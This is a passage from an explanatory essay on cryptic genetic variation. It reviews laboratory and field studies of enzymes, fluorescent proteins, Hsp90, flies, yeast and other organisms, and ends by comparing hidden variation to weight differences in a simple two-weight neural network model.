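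To look for new functions, they screened mutants of each parent on five other substrates, including the anti-inflammatory drug naproxen and the heart drug propranolol, for a total of 8,160 mutant-substrate pairs per parent. They found 13 improved mutants of the stable enzyme and 4 of the marginal one. If both parents were equally likely to yield improved mutants, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so the count alone is modest evidence that the stable parent yields more.

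These data also can't show whether useful mutations are especially destabilizing, as they were in the simulation. If only the share of mutants that stayed folded mattered, the 17 improved mutants would have split about 11 to 6. The observed split of 13 to 4 is too close to that to distinguish the two explanations, and Bloom and colleagues left the question open.

Their more direct evidence comes from putting the same mutation into both parents. Naproxen carries a negative charge, and the pocket where P450 BM3 holds its substrate is oily, which probably keeps naproxen out. A mutation called L75R puts a positively charged amino acid in the pocket. It made the stable enzyme active on naproxen and lowered its half-inactivation temperature by 8 degrees. In the marginal enzyme, it produced only inactive, misfolded protein. A second mutation, F275S, made the stable enzyme active on another substrate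 and lowered its half-inactivation temperature by 7 degrees, and again the marginal enzyme didn't fold. A third mutation, which had little effect on stability, slightly improved both enzymes.

New activities did not always require extra stability. The only mutant that gained activity on phenoxyacetic acid, which neither parent could use, came from the marginally stable enzyme and was about as stable as its parent. None of that enzyme's improved mutants had lost more than 3 degrees of stability, whereas the stable enzyme's had lost as much as 14. The stable enzyme could thus also use beneficial mutations that were too destabilizing for the marginal one.

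An experiment with a different protein varied the margin by changing the temperature instead of the sequence. In *High temperature delays and low temperature accelerates evolution of a new protein* (2024), researchers evolved a green fluorescent protein toward yellow in *E. coli* at 25, 37 and 44 °C, with four replicate populations at each temperature. Only the yellowest 0.5 percent of cells survived each generation. The color shifted fastest at 25 °C and most slowly at 44 °C. This contradicted the researchers' initial hypothesis, but the threshold model would predict it because heat uses up part of a protein's margin. Temperature also changes much else in a living cell, so this result supports the model less directly than L75R does.

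### Drift in activities that selection ignores

Spare stability changes which future mutations a protein can survive. Neutral mutations can also change a protein's existing activities, if those activities don't affect fitness. Most enzymes weakly speed up reactions besides their main one, and biochemists call these side activities promiscuous functions.

Bloom, Romero and colleagues (2007), in *Neutral genetic drift can alter promiscuous protein functions, potentially aiding functional evolution*, asked how much the side activities of the enzyme P450 BM3 change while selection preserves its main activity. All their enzymes descended from one parent. In each generation, they introduced random mutations and discarded any mutant whose bacterial extract converted less than 75 percent as much of the usual substrate, 12-pNCA, as the parent's did. Every remaining mutant had an equal chance of carrying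 on to the next generation, however active it was, so a mutation could spread only by drift.

They measured the activity of 34 of the resulting enzymes, which had four amino acid changes on average, on 12-pNCA and five other substrates. Activity on 12-pNCA had risen modestly or fallen slightly. On the other substrates, some enzymes had become nearly four times as active as the parent, and others had lost activity to a similar degree. The 34 may not represent all the enzymes that survived the drift, because the researchers excluded ten that the bacteria made in amounts too small to measure accurately.

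The differences in side activity are cryptic genetic variation in a strict sense. If one of the other substrates suddenly mattered, selection could start with an enzyme several times better than the parent, without the further mutation needed in Draghi and colleagues' model. Bloom and colleagues did not go on to select for activity on another substrate, so they showed that useful starting points accumulate but not that evolution from them is faster. A fourfold change is also small compared with the 10- to 40-fold gains that researchers have obtained by selecting P450 BM3 directly for a new activity.

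Two trends accounted for 82 percent of the variation in activity among the enzymes. A general rise or fall in activity on all six substrates explained 62 percent, and a shift in preference between substrates with fused rings and those built around a phenolic ether explained 20 percent. An enzyme that had improved on one substrate had therefore usually improved on chemically similar ones too. This link also limited the drift. Few enzymes lost much activity on the substrate most similar to 12-pNCA, presumably because selection for activity on 12-pNCA preserved activity on both.

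Drift had not yet had its full effect, as enzymes with more mutations tended to differ more from the parent. The correlation was weak but statistically significant, at 0.22 across all substrates. The five enzymes with a mutation close to the pocket changed more, by about 1.8-fold on average compared with 1.4-fold for the other 29. But many of those 29 also changed substantially, which suggests that the sites of hidden variation are hard to guess from an enzyme's structure alone.

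### Population size and robustness

The enzymes in this study came from an experiment that Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007) reported in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*. They originally ran it to test whether neutral evolution alone makes proteins more robust to mutations. Selection for a protein's function doesn't directly favor robustness, because robustness gives an individual no immediate benefit. But a theory by van Nimwegen and coworkers predicts that robustness should still rise in large populations.

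This is because robust genotypes leave more working descendants. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 60 percent of genotype X's mutants still work, but only 30 percent of genotype Y's do. In a large population with frequent mutation, X leaves twice as many working mutants as Y, and those mutants tend to be robust themselves, so the population gathers around genotypes like X. In a population that consists of one sequence at a time, when a mutant of Y fails, the population stays at Y until another mutant comes along. It reaches fragile genotypes less often than robust ones but stays at them longer. The two effects cancel, so over the long run the population spends equal time at every working genotype.

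The researchers imitated both cases. One population had 435 mutants per generation and ran for 15 generations, and every mutant that passed the 75 percent test contributed equally to the next generation. The researchers also ran 22 lines of a single sequence each for 25 generations. In each line, they tested one mutant per generation and went back to the old sequence if it failed. The mutation rate was about 1.4 DNA changes per gene per generation throughout.

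At the end, 50 percent of new mutants from the large population still passed the test, compared with 39 percent from the single-sequence lines. With 435 mutants assayed in each case, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Proteins from the large population were also more stable on average to heat and urea, as the threshold model predicts if stability caused the robustness. The bacteria also accumulated more of these proteins, which could result from their stability or be a separate source of robustness.

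The gap opened because the single-sequence lines lost robustness, while the large population gained little. The parent enzyme had a pass rate of 48 percent. It came from 16 earlier generations of drift in a population of 174, at a higher mutation rate, so it was probably already about as robust as a large population would make it. This is compatible with the theory, which concerns the long-run level for each kind of population. However, the experiment had only one large population, and its steady pass rate over 15 generations is the main evidence that a second would have behaved similarly.

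This happens in nature only if the population size times the mutation rate per protein is much greater than 1. That product was about 600 in the experiment. Bloom and colleagues cite estimates of 10 to 100 for typical bacterial proteins, and think it is probably higher in many viruses and too low in humans. Large microbial populations may therefore maintain spare stability without any selection for it, which would help them tolerate useful but destabilizing mutations.

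### From yellow to green

The P450 experiments show that hidden differences exist and affect which mutations a protein can accept. In *Cryptic genetic variation accelerates evolution by opening access to diverse adaptive peaks*, Zheng, Payne and Wagner (2019) let populations of a yellow fluorescent protein accumulate mutations in *E. coli* while selecting for yellow. They then selected these populations, along with others that had no stored variation, for green fluorescence, a step the drift study left out. The ribozyme experiment used the same two-phase design.

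The populations with stored variation reached higher fitness and a greater variety of genotypes, while those without it converged on similar genotypes. The stored mutations were initially neutral or harmful, but they loosened the constraints on the order in which useful mutations could arise, so replicates could climb different adaptive peaks. Hidden variation therefore made evolution both faster and less predictable. Zheng expects the work to help engineers find new ways to evolve useful molecules in the laboratory, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Hidden genetic variations power evolutionary leaps*.

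If stored variation is what helps a population evolve a new function, populations under weak selection should do best, because they keep more mutations. *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability* (Zheng, Guo and Wagner, 2020) tested this by putting populations under strong, weak or no selection for yellow fluorescence, with four replicates of each. All twelve populations went through four rounds of mutation, with about 0.84 amino acid changes per protein per round. Strong selection kept only about the brightest fifth of yellow cells each round, while weak selection kept any cell that glowed above the background level. All the populations then went through four rounds of selection for green fluorescence, in which only the top 0.01 percent of cells survived.

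After the yellow phase, the weakly selected populations had more mutations and more genetic diversity than the strongly selected ones. But the strongly selected populations evolved green fluorescence fastest and were significantly brighter than the weakly selected ones in the first two rounds. The unselected populations did worst. Their yellow fluorescence had fallen to less than 5 percent of the original, so most of their variation was harmful.

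Two mutations produced the change of color. Alone, one raised green fluorescence about ninefold and the other about twofold, and together they moved the emission peak from 530 to 512 nanometers. Both spread through all twelve populations. The strongly selected populations did not begin the green phase with these mutations at higher frequency, and one of the two was significantly rarer there than in the other populations.

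The strongly selected populations could carry the new mutations without losing function. Mutations that don't change the color arise about 400 times as often as the two that do, so most proteins that gain a green mutation pick up harmful ones too. When Zheng and colleagues mutated the populations again at the end of the yellow phase, the share of variants that glowed greener than the original protein was 3.8 times as high in the strongly selected populations as in the weakly selected ones, and more than 300 times as high as in the unselected ones.

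Much of this robustness came from five mutations that had become more common under strong selection. They improved foldability, the share of protein chains that reach the right shape, rather than stability, which is how firmly the protein holds that shape. Foldability had plenty of room to improve, because fewer than half of the original protein's molecules refolded correctly within a day after the researchers unfolded them. The strongly selected proteins were more stable than the others only above 65 °C, far above the 37 °C at which the cells grew. The threshold model thus seems to need broadening, so that the margin can lie in anything that determines how much working protein a cell has.

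The researchers separated this robustness from the direct gain in brightness. One of the five mutations, F47L, raised the number of green cells by about 7 percent when the protein had no other new mutations. When they added random mutations to the proteins with and without F47L, the advantage grew to 39 percent. They estimated that robustness accounted for more than three quarters of the benefit, on average, across the five mutations.

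The two fluorescent-protein experiments are compatible because they made different comparisons. The 2019 experiment compared populations with and without stored mutations. In the 2020 experiment, every population had stored some mutations, and the treatments differed in which ones survived. That experiment had no group that went straight to the green phase, so it doesn't show whether weakly selected populations are better or worse off than populations with no stored variation. It does show that more variation isn't always more useful, because much of the extra variation under weak selection was harmful.

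It also complicates the idea of a hidden store. The five foldability mutations made cells more yellow and spread for that reason, so only their value for evolving green was hidden. Yellow fluorescence in the strongly selected populations rose by 92.5 percent over the four rounds. Selection could therefore build up potential for a new function as a side effect of improving the old one. Zheng and colleagues note that they used a high mutation rate and leave open whether strong selection has the same advantage at lower rates, where fewer harmful mutations would accompany each useful one and robustness would matter less.

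### When the best starter ends worse

In the examples so far, the hidden differences have fitted a simple scale on which more spare stability or better folding is an advantage. Baier, Hong and colleagues studied differences that don't fit such a scale (*Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes*, 2019). They took four metallo-β-lactamases, related bacterial enzymes that naturally break down antibiotics but have diverged in sequence, and evolved each one in the laboratory toward the same new function.

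One enzyme that started with low fitness on the new task plateaued at a much higher fitness than the others, mainly by becoming a better catalyst. The enzyme with the highest initial activity did less well. Its gains came from a mix of changes in how much of the protein the cells made, how its copies joined together and how active it was.

Baier and colleagues traced the divergence to differences that didn't show in the enzymes' natural function, including small differences in how amino acids sit in the active site, where the reaction takes place. Because of epistasis, the same mutation could help in one enzyme and do little in another. Testing the new activity at the start would therefore have led to the wrong choice of enzyme. A more stable protein has more mutations available to it, but its stability doesn't determine which of them lead to a good solution or how good the best reachable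 solution is.

The result also limits what we can conclude from the earlier comparisons. Bloom and colleagues compared a single pair of P450s, and the Zheng experiments all began with one fluorescent protein. Each study shows how a hidden difference can matter, but with four related enzymes, the initial ranking didn't predict the final one. Four enzymes are too few to tell how often such reversals happen, and these were seen with a particular new task.

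### Thermostable ancestors

If spare stability helps proteins acquire new functions, it may have left traces in evolutionary history. Biologists can look for these traces by ancestral reconstruction, in which they infer the likely sequence of an extinct protein from its living descendants, build the gene and measure the protein that a cell makes from it. *Thermostable ancestors enabled evolutionary diversification of promiscuous chemical defence enzymes* (2026) applied this method to CYP2, the largest and most diverse vertebrate P450 family, with 33 subfamilies.

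The reconstructed ancestor of the CYP2C subfamily had to be 13.5 to 22 degrees hotter than the ancestors of the other subfamilies compared before half of it unfolded. CYP2C has also produced roughly four times as many functional present-day forms as the others. It belongs to a larger branch, CYP2CEH, which has diversified the most of the CYP2 branches studied so far and whose ancestor is the most stable yet reconstructed. We would expect this pattern if stability had let these enzymes accept useful but destabilizing mutations.

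The comparison can't show that stability caused the diversification. CYP2C and CYP2CEH are not independent cases, since one descends from the other and probably inherited much of its stability. Together they are little more than one example of a stable lineage that diversified. The number of living forms also depends on how often genes were duplicated and lost, and on how many different chemicals the animals had to deal with. A lineage that started from a stable protein could have diversified for those reasons instead.

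Reconstruction may make ancestral proteins seem more stable than they were. The method infers the most probable amino acid at each position, which tends to favor common amino acids, and these are often stabilizing. If the size of this error depends on how many living sequences are available, it would be correlated with the quantity the researchers want to explain. The error might not account for a gap of 13.5 degrees or more, but the gap doesn't directly measure the stability of the real ancestors.

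The researchers write that the extra stability "may be the reason" for the larger number of living forms, which is more cautious than the "enabled" in their title. Researchers could run a stronger test, similar to the 2006 experiment, by evolving the CYP2C ancestor and a less stable relative under the same conditions, preferably along with a version of each that a few added mutations had made more or less stable. They could then see whether the number of new activities depended on stability or lineage. If it depended on stability, that would show that stability can have this effect in these enzymes, but not that it explains how the family diversified over hundreds of millions of years.

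## Does hidden variation matter in whole organisms and wild populations?

Researchers can control every mutation and choose the new task when they study ribozymes or single proteins. They have less control with animals and plants, which have thousands of genes, usually reproduce sexually and meet conditions that nobody designed. The evidence that hidden variation matters in these organisms starts with experiments on fruit flies in the 1950s, and biologists still disagree about how to interpret much of the later work.

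### Waddington's flies

Conrad Waddington wanted to show how a trait that an animal develops in response to its environment could become inherited. In a 1953 experiment, he heat-shocked developing fruit flies, and some of them grew up with an altered pattern of wing veins. He bred from the flies that showed the change most strongly, heat-shocked their offspring and selected again. Eventually the selected lines grew the altered veins without heat shock. In 1956 he reported the same outcome with ether, which makes some flies develop one body part in the form of another. Waddington called the process genetic assimilation.

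Ordinary selection on hidden differences can produce this result, even though it looks like the inheritance of an acquired trait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flies inherit a tendency toward altered veins that follows a bell curve, and that the veins change only in flies more than 4 standard deviations above the starting average. About one fly in 30,000 would have altered veins. If heat adds 3 standard deviations to every fly's tendency, the trait appears in 16 percent of heated flies, and a breeder can select them. If selection then raises the average inherited tendency by 3 standard deviations without changing the spread, 98 percent of heated flies and 16 percent of unheated flies have altered veins.

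On this account, heat shows the breeder which flies already carry the alleles. This requires the starting population to vary genetically. In a genetically uniform line, every fly inherits the same tendency, so breeding from the flies that respond has no effect unless new mutations arise. Waddington's experiments show that hidden variation can respond to selection. Because he chose which flies would breed, they don't show that any natural environment would favor such wings.

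Suzuki and Nijhout later produced a trait closer to one found in nature. Larvae of the hornworm *Manduca sexta* normally keep the same color across the ordinary range of temperatures. A heat shock exposed hidden differences in color, and after 13 generations of selection the researchers had a line whose color switched with temperature within that range. A related species has the same switch in the wild, where it is probably useful.

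### Half the usual Hsp90

In 1998, Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist connected results like Waddington's to the protein Hsp90, which helps fold many of the proteins that carry signals while the body forms. They studied flies with a defective copy of its gene and flies treated with a drug that blocks the protein. Some developed abnormalities, which could affect nearly any adult structure. The type of abnormality depended on the strain, and flies from wild populations also developed abnormalities. When the researchers bred from abnormal flies, the traits became more common and soon appeared in flies with normal Hsp90.

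Biologists first thought Hsp90 was a buffer that suppresses the effects of genetic variation throughout the genome, according to the review *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map*. In *A Flurry of Folding Problems*, Lindquist told Gitschier that yeast cells normally need only a little of their Hsp90 but need all of it under stress. A stressful new environment could therefore use up the spare Hsp90 and expose hidden variation just when a population may need new traits. Siegal and Masel (2012), in *Hsp90 depletion goes wild*, point out that this exposure could end when the stress does. If the new conditions last, genetic assimilation could make a newly exposed trait permanent.

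### Released or created?

In 2010, Specchia and coworkers offered a different explanation. Animal genomes contain transposable elements, DNA that can move or copy itself to new places. In the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, a system of small RNAs that depends on Hsp90 suppresses these elements. If Hsp90 fails, an element can jump into a gene and damage it. Specchia and coworkers traced one abnormality, of the kind that Rutherford and Lindquist had seen, to a new insertion. If insertions also explained the other abnormalities, impairing Hsp90 would have created the variation rather than revealed variation the flies already carried.

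Both explanations predict traits that persist after Hsp90 returns to normal, and both allow for the abnormalities being rare. *Transposons, environmental changes, and heritable induced phenotypic variability* (2014), by Piacentini, Fanti and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Specchia's, points out that they appear at low frequency. The abnormalities also depend on the strain, which fits the release of hidden variation better, because there is no obvious reason why new insertions should give each strain its own typical abnormality.

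To tell whether impairing Hsp90 released existing variation or created new variation, a researcher can find the DNA difference behind a trait and look for it in ancestors from before the impairment. If the ancestors carried it, the impairment released its effect, and if they didn't, it arose later, because of the impairment or by chance. Repeating the treatment is a weaker test. If the impairment only releases existing variation, the same strain should give the same traits each time, and a genetically uniform strain should give no new heritable differences.

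In *Hsp90 and Environmental Stress Transform the Adaptive Value of Natural Genetic Variation*, Jarosz and Lindquist (2010) impaired Hsp90 in diverse yeast strains. Most of the resulting traits depended on genetic differences that the strains already had, in both protein-coding and regulatory sequences, and several were mapped to specific alleles. High temperature changed the traits in similar ways, so the effect doesn't depend on a drug. Some of the exposed traits improved growth in particular conditions.

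In reply to Specchia and coworkers, Siegal and Masel argue that transposable elements become active only after a much larger loss of Hsp90 than in Rutherford and Lindquist's mutant flies, which had roughly half the usual amount. Their evidence is partly indirect and involves Piwi, a protein that works with Hsp90 to silence these elements. In a strain prone to outgrowths from the eye, mothers with only one working copy of the *piwi* gene had many more young with outgrowths, yet their transposable elements were no more active than usual. Mothers with one working copy of the Hsp90 gene also had more affected young. Half the normal dose of Piwi therefore seems enough to keep the elements silenced but not to hide the eye defect, and Siegal and Masel infer that the same is true of Hsp90.

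A natural allele gives more direct support. Chen and Wagner found wild flies with an insertion next to the Hsp90 gene that halves the gene's activity. Under inbreeding, flies with this allele lost fitness faster than flies with the common version, and the gap widened in the heat. Chen and Wagner had crossed the two types several times before inbreeding them, which spread any extra transposable elements evenly between them. The faster decline is therefore more likely to come from variation the flies already carried than from those elements, and in this case the variation that low Hsp90 exposed was harmful.

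*Evidence for an Epigenetic Mechanism by which Hsp90 Acts as a Capacitor* (2002) reports that impaired Hsp90 produced variation even in flies with almost no genetic differences. It proposes an epigenetic explanation, in which cells inherit a change in how they use their genes while the DNA sequence stays the same. Such variation would come from neither released alleles nor new mutations. The release of existing genetic variation is well supported in yeast and likely for many of the fly traits, but a new trait in an Hsp90-deficient fly does not by itself prove cryptic genetic variation.

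### A general buffer, or one gene among many?

Critics have also objected that Hsp90 is an exceptional protein. It is abundant and interacts, directly or indirectly, with about a tenth of the proteins in the cell, so the effects of impairing it may not generalize to other genes. Siegal and Masel raise the opposite possibility, that Hsp90 might not stand out if researchers impaired every other gene in turn. In a screen for yeast genes whose loss makes cell shape more variable among genetically identical cells, genes that organize chromosomes turned up more often than expected, but genes for proteins that help others fold, like Hsp90, did not.

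Richardson and colleagues had already argued that selection can make an ordinary gene look like a general buffer. *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* (Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) tested this for Hsp90 by comparing mutations that selection had filtered with mutations it had barely acted on.

To test mutations that selection had barely affected, the researchers used 94 yeast lines descended from one ancestor. Each line had been regrown 100 times from a single randomly chosen colony, over about 2,060 generations, so even harmful mutations could persist. The lines had about four single-letter mutations each, along with changes in repetitive DNA. The researchers grew every line with and without a low dose of a drug that blocks Hsp90, photographed the cells and reduced 132 measurements of cell shape to 29 composite traits. If Hsp90 buffers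 mutations in general, the drug should make the lines differ more. It made them differ less in seven of the 29 traits and significantly more in none.

They then repeated the experiment on four collections of brewing and wild yeasts, whose genetic differences had survived selection. The drug tended to increase the differences between these strains. To check that the ancestor of the 94 lines wasn't unusual, they also tested 78 offspring of a cross between two distant strains. Selection had acted on the parents' alleles but not on the new combinations, and the drug again tended to reduce the differences between the offspring.

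So Hsp90 does conceal much of the variation found in nature, but mainly because natural selection has removed the variation it doesn't conceal. In the 94 lines, Hsp90 enhanced the effects of new mutations slightly more often than it hid them. It also appears to enhance the effects of some useful mutations in the fungus *Candida albicans*. The review *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* describes work in which fewer drug-resistant mutants appeared when Hsp90 activity was reduced, because the resistance depended on Hsp90.

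In all the collections, the drug mostly changed cell shape in ways that neither hid nor enhanced the variation between strains. Suppose one strain has a bud angle of 10 degrees and another has 20, and the drug swaps them. Both strains have changed, but the variation between them is the same. This is ordinary epistasis, and Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues suggest that biologists call it that rather than speak of buffers.

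The experiment also helps distinguish the release of existing variation from the creation of new variation, although the researchers designed it for another purpose. Each strain's value is an average over hundreds of cells, so a new mutation in one cell would hardly change it. The extra differences among the natural strains must therefore come almost entirely from alleles they already had.

### How much lies hidden

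If many genes can hide the effects of others, hidden variation should be common, and it is. The vulva of the worm *C. elegans* forms from three of six candidate cells, and it almost always forms correctly in wild strains, even though the signals that instruct the cells differ between strains. *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* describes two strains with normal vulvas, a wild one called AB1 and the standard laboratory strain N2, in which a marker for one of these signaling pathways differs about twofold in strength. When researchers gave both strains a mutation that weakens the pathway, N2 developed many more defects than AB1.

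A change in the gene *nath-10* accounts for about half of that difference in defects. This cryptic allele is well documented, but it is weak evidence about wild populations because the N2 version, which spread through its effects on reproduction, probably arose after people began growing the strain in the laboratory.

Zan and Carlborg's reanalysis of yeast strains, all offspring of a laboratory strain and a vineyard strain, shows that interactions between genetic sites depend heavily on the growth medium. Of the 212 interacting pairs, 160 were detectable on only one of the 20 media, though some weak interactions probably just missed the statistical threshold on the others.

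One site acted like a capacitor, though only on some media. On a medium with the plant hormone indoleacetic acid, it interacted with seven other sites, and strains with one version of it showed much more heritable variation in growth than strains with the other. The gap in heritability (the share of variation due to genes) was 0.38, compared with 0.13 on a medium with formamide and 0.06 when the sugar raffinose replaced glucose.

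These numbers are probably higher than they would be in a wild population. In a cross between two strains, each parent's allele has a frequency of about one half, the frequency at which an allele contributes the most variance. The same allele at a frequency of 5 percent would contribute only about a fifth as much. The offspring also carry combinations of alleles that a wild population may never have contained.

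### New conditions that release nothing

A new environment may not release hidden variation, even when there is a lot of it. Wood and Brodie pooled studies that had measured genetic variation in more than one environment and compared G, a table showing how much genetic variance each trait has and how the traits vary together. If new environments usually release hidden variation, G should differ in a consistent way between familiar and novel ones. *Natural selection mediated by seasonal time constraints increases the alignment between evolvability* (Johansson, Watts and colleagues, 2021) reports that Wood and Brodie found no significant effect of novelty. It also cites a second meta-analysis, by Noble and coworkers, in which total genetic variation was on average no greater in novel environments than in ancestral ones.

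An average near zero could hide real releases of variation in some traits if other traits lose variation in the same environments. It could also arise because researchers disagree about what counts as a novel environment, as Wood and Brodie suggested. Johansson and colleagues tried to settle this with an experiment in which they controlled the novelty themselves.

Researchers collected eggs of the damselfly *Lestes sponsa* from Poland and from northern Sweden, where summers are short. The larvae use day length to judge how fast they must develop. The researchers raised larvae from both regions under the day lengths and temperatures of each region. Neither group had experienced the other's day lengths for thousands of generations. The researchers estimated genetic variation in body size, mass, wing length and development time from the differences between families of siblings.

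Total genetic variation did not rise under foreign day lengths. The Polish families tended to differ more in development time under northern days, but the Swedish families showed no such increase under southern days. The relationship between traits did change. Under northern days, families from both regions grew larger if they took longer to develop, while under southern days development time and size were unrelated. As in much of the yeast work, the new conditions changed the pattern of genetic differences more than the amount.

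Johansson and colleagues suggest that selection may still act on the genes behind these responses, or did until recently. Southern damselflies also use day length to time their growth, and they too faced short seasons during the last ice age. Selection would then have left little hidden variation for the foreign day lengths to release, even though the damselflies tested had never experienced them. This explanation is reasonable, but it shows how hard it is to test the general claim that novel environments release hidden variation. Without an independent measure of novelty, a biologist can explain any failure to find release by saying that the environment wasn't novel enough. The experiment could also have missed a modest increase, because estimates of genetic variance from a few dozen families are imprecise.

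### Crowded tadpoles

The shrimp diet that Terry and colleagues gave to spadefoot tadpoles probably counts as a novel condition. The researchers raised tadpoles from eight clutches, with three or eight siblings per container, and fed them either fish pellets, which stood in for the ancestral diet, or shrimp. They estimated the heritability of each trait from how much families differed.

| Trait | Pellets, 3 tadpoles | Shrimp, 3 tadpoles | Pellets, 8 tadpoles | Shrimp, 8 tadpoles |
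| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Body size | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Gut length | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Jaw muscle area | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Tail depth | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The new diet raised the heritability of body size, gut length and jaw muscle in crowded containers but lowered all three in uncrowded ones. Opposite effects like these may be one reason averages over many studies are near zero. In the wild, the tadpoles' relatives grow into carnivores when they are crowded and eat shrimp, so the result is consistent with hidden variation having supplied the raw material for the evolution of carnivory.

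The statistical support is weaker than it looks. The researchers drew 10,000 resamples from their model for each treatment and tested whether the two sets differed. Every comparison gave a tiny p-value, but these p-values shrink as the number of resamples grows, while the genetic information still comes from eight families. Even with perfect measurements of every family's average, the 95 percent confidence interval for a variance estimated from eight families runs from about 0.4 to 4 times the estimate, so the rise in gut length from 0.27 to 0.66 could be chance. Tail depth, which Terry and colleagues describe as largely unaffected, rose from 0.04 to 0.26 in uncrowded tadpoles, a larger increase than some they count as release.

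### Adaptation in nature

To show that hidden variation drove an adaptation in the wild, a researcher would have to find the alleles behind the adaptation, show that they had little effect in the old environment, and show that the population carried them before the change. The natural cases biologists cite most often meet only part of this standard.

McGuigan and coworkers raised ocean sticklebacks in water with little salt, and additive genetic variance in body size rose markedly. Sticklebacks that colonized fresh water evolved smaller bodies, so hidden variation in the ocean fish could have supplied the change. Surface-dwelling relatives of blind cavefish vary more in eye size after growing up in water with as few dissolved salts as cave water. Such water also reduces Hsp90 activity. *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal* makes a stronger claim,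 attributing an adaptive reduction in eye size to HSP90's release of variation and to one particular gene. The stickleback and cavefish experiments used living populations in place of the ancestors, so they show only that suitable variation could have been available. The real ancestors may have adapted through alleles whose effects were already visible, or through new mutations.

Studies of maize come closer to identifying the alleles. Its wild ancestor, teosinte, varies little in the branching and flower traits that distinguish it from maize. When geneticists crossed various teosinte plants with a single inbred maize strain, the teosinte genomes differed in their effects on seven traits. Some of the genome regions responsible may be the same ones that separate maize from teosinte today. But early farmers did the selecting, and the cross exposed the variation by adding maize genes that the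 first cultivated plants lacked.

Hidden variation is therefore abundant, and it can contribute to adaptation in the laboratory, but its role in natural adaptation is plausible but not yet demonstrated. Genetic assimilation takes several generations, and Siegal and Masel note that nobody knows whether the effects of an Hsp90 shortage last that long. The yeast prion persists across generations because daughter cells inherit it, but stressed flies may have no equivalent.

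The variation that a new environment releases may also be harmful. Siegal and Masel call many of the deformities in Hsp90-deficient flies "monstrous" and irrelevant to adaptation. Not every deformity is harmful, however. Carey, Gorman and Rutherford (2006), in *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change*, bred fly lines that differed up to 120-fold in how often a deformed eye appeared, and found no measurable difference in survival, lifespan or competitive ability. But laboratory flies have food within reach and no predators, and even there the deformity gave no measurable advantage.

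Some geneticists suspect that modern diets, tobacco and pollution, which are new to our species, have turned alleles that were harmless for most of human history into risk factors for disease. If so, the genetic share of the risk of common diseases should rise under modern conditions, but there is little direct evidence yet on whether it does.

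## What in a trained network could play the part of cryptic variation?

A neural network's weights do a job similar to that of DNA. They determine how the network responds to every input, and developers copy them to make another network like the first. The nearest counterpart to cryptic variation is therefore a difference in weights between two networks that do equally well on their training data. A model with only two weights can show how such a difference arises and what reveals it.

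### A model with two weights

The model takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and outputs y = w1·x1 + w2·x2. It should learn to output x1 and ignore x2, but the two are equal in every training example. This could happen if x1 indicated whether a photograph shows a cow, x2 indicated whether it shows grass, and the training photographs showed grass exactly when they showed a cow. On the training data, the output is (w1 + w2)·x1, so any weights with w1 + w2 = 1 have zero loss. The weights (1, 0) follow the intended rule, (0, 1) copy the wrong input and (0.5, 0.5) average the two.

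The point on the line that training reaches depends on the starting weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would lower the loss. Because x1 and x2 are always equal, both weights get the same change. If the weights start at (0.8, 0), their sum is 0.2 too low, so each rises by 0.1 and training ends at (0.9, 0.1). If they start at (0, 0.8), training ends at (0.1, 0.9). Both trained models are correct on every training input.

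On the input (1, −1), the correct output is 1. The first model outputs 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the second outputs 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The difference in their weights existed before training and had no effect during it. Raising w1 by δ and lowering w2 by δ changes the output by δ(x1 − x2), which is zero on the training data and 2δ on (1, −1). Similarly, an allele can add nothing to a fish's length in cool water and a millimeter in warm water.

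Suppose a developer fine-tunes both models on the input (1, −1) with a target of 1, using squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.05. If the error is e, each step moves the two weights by 0.1e in opposite directions. This moves the output by 0.2e, so each step multiplies the error by 0.8. The first model starts with an error of 0.2 and comes within 0.1 of the target in 4 steps. The second starts with an error of 1.8 and needs 13. If the developer stops after 4 steps, the outputs are 0.92 and 0.26. One weight rises by as much as the other falls, so their sum stays at 1 and both models still solve the old task. With more steps, the difference between the models shrinks as both approach the weights (1, 0).

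The hidden difference works here like the one in the ribozyme experiment, where part of the population was already close to a solution. But its effect depends on the new task. If the target on (1, −1) were 5, far from either model's output, the two models would need 17 and 19 steps.

Fine-tuning can also bring out the difference on the old inputs. Suppose the developer trains both models on the input (1, 0) with a target of 1. Only w1 changes, rising to 1 in both models, so their weights become (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.9). On (1, 1), where both used to output the correct value of 1, they now output 1.1 and 1.9. The developer could not have predicted which model would change more by testing them on the original training data.

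Weight decay, a common addition to training, slowly removes the hidden difference by penalizing large weights, for example by adding 0.01 × (w1² + w2²) to the loss. The training data change both weights equally, so only the penalty affects the difference between them, shrinking it a little at each step. With training inputs of (1, 1) and a step size of 0.05, the difference shrinks by a factor of 0.999 per step. Both models learn the training task within a few dozen steps, but the difference takes about 700 steps to halve and about 4,400 to fall from 0.8 to 0.01. Stopping training when the loss levels off would therefore leave nearly all of the difference in place.

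After long training with weight decay, both models are close to (0.5, 0.5) and output about 0 on the input (1, −1), which is wrong. Each would need 11 steps of the same fine-tuning to come within 0.1 of the target. Weight decay has removed the variation between the models but not their reliance on x2. If every training run ends in the same place, comparing runs can't reveal a fault they all share.

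### From two weights to many

In the two-weight model, the loss changes when the weights move in the direction (1, 1) but stays at zero when they move in the direction (1, −1). Larger models can have many zero-loss directions. In a linear model with a single output, each training example constrains the weights in at most one direction, so a model with a million weights and ten thousand examples has at least 990,000 directions in which the weights can move without changing the training loss. Neural networks aren't linear, and their low-loss regions curve, but they too usually have far more weights than the training data determine.

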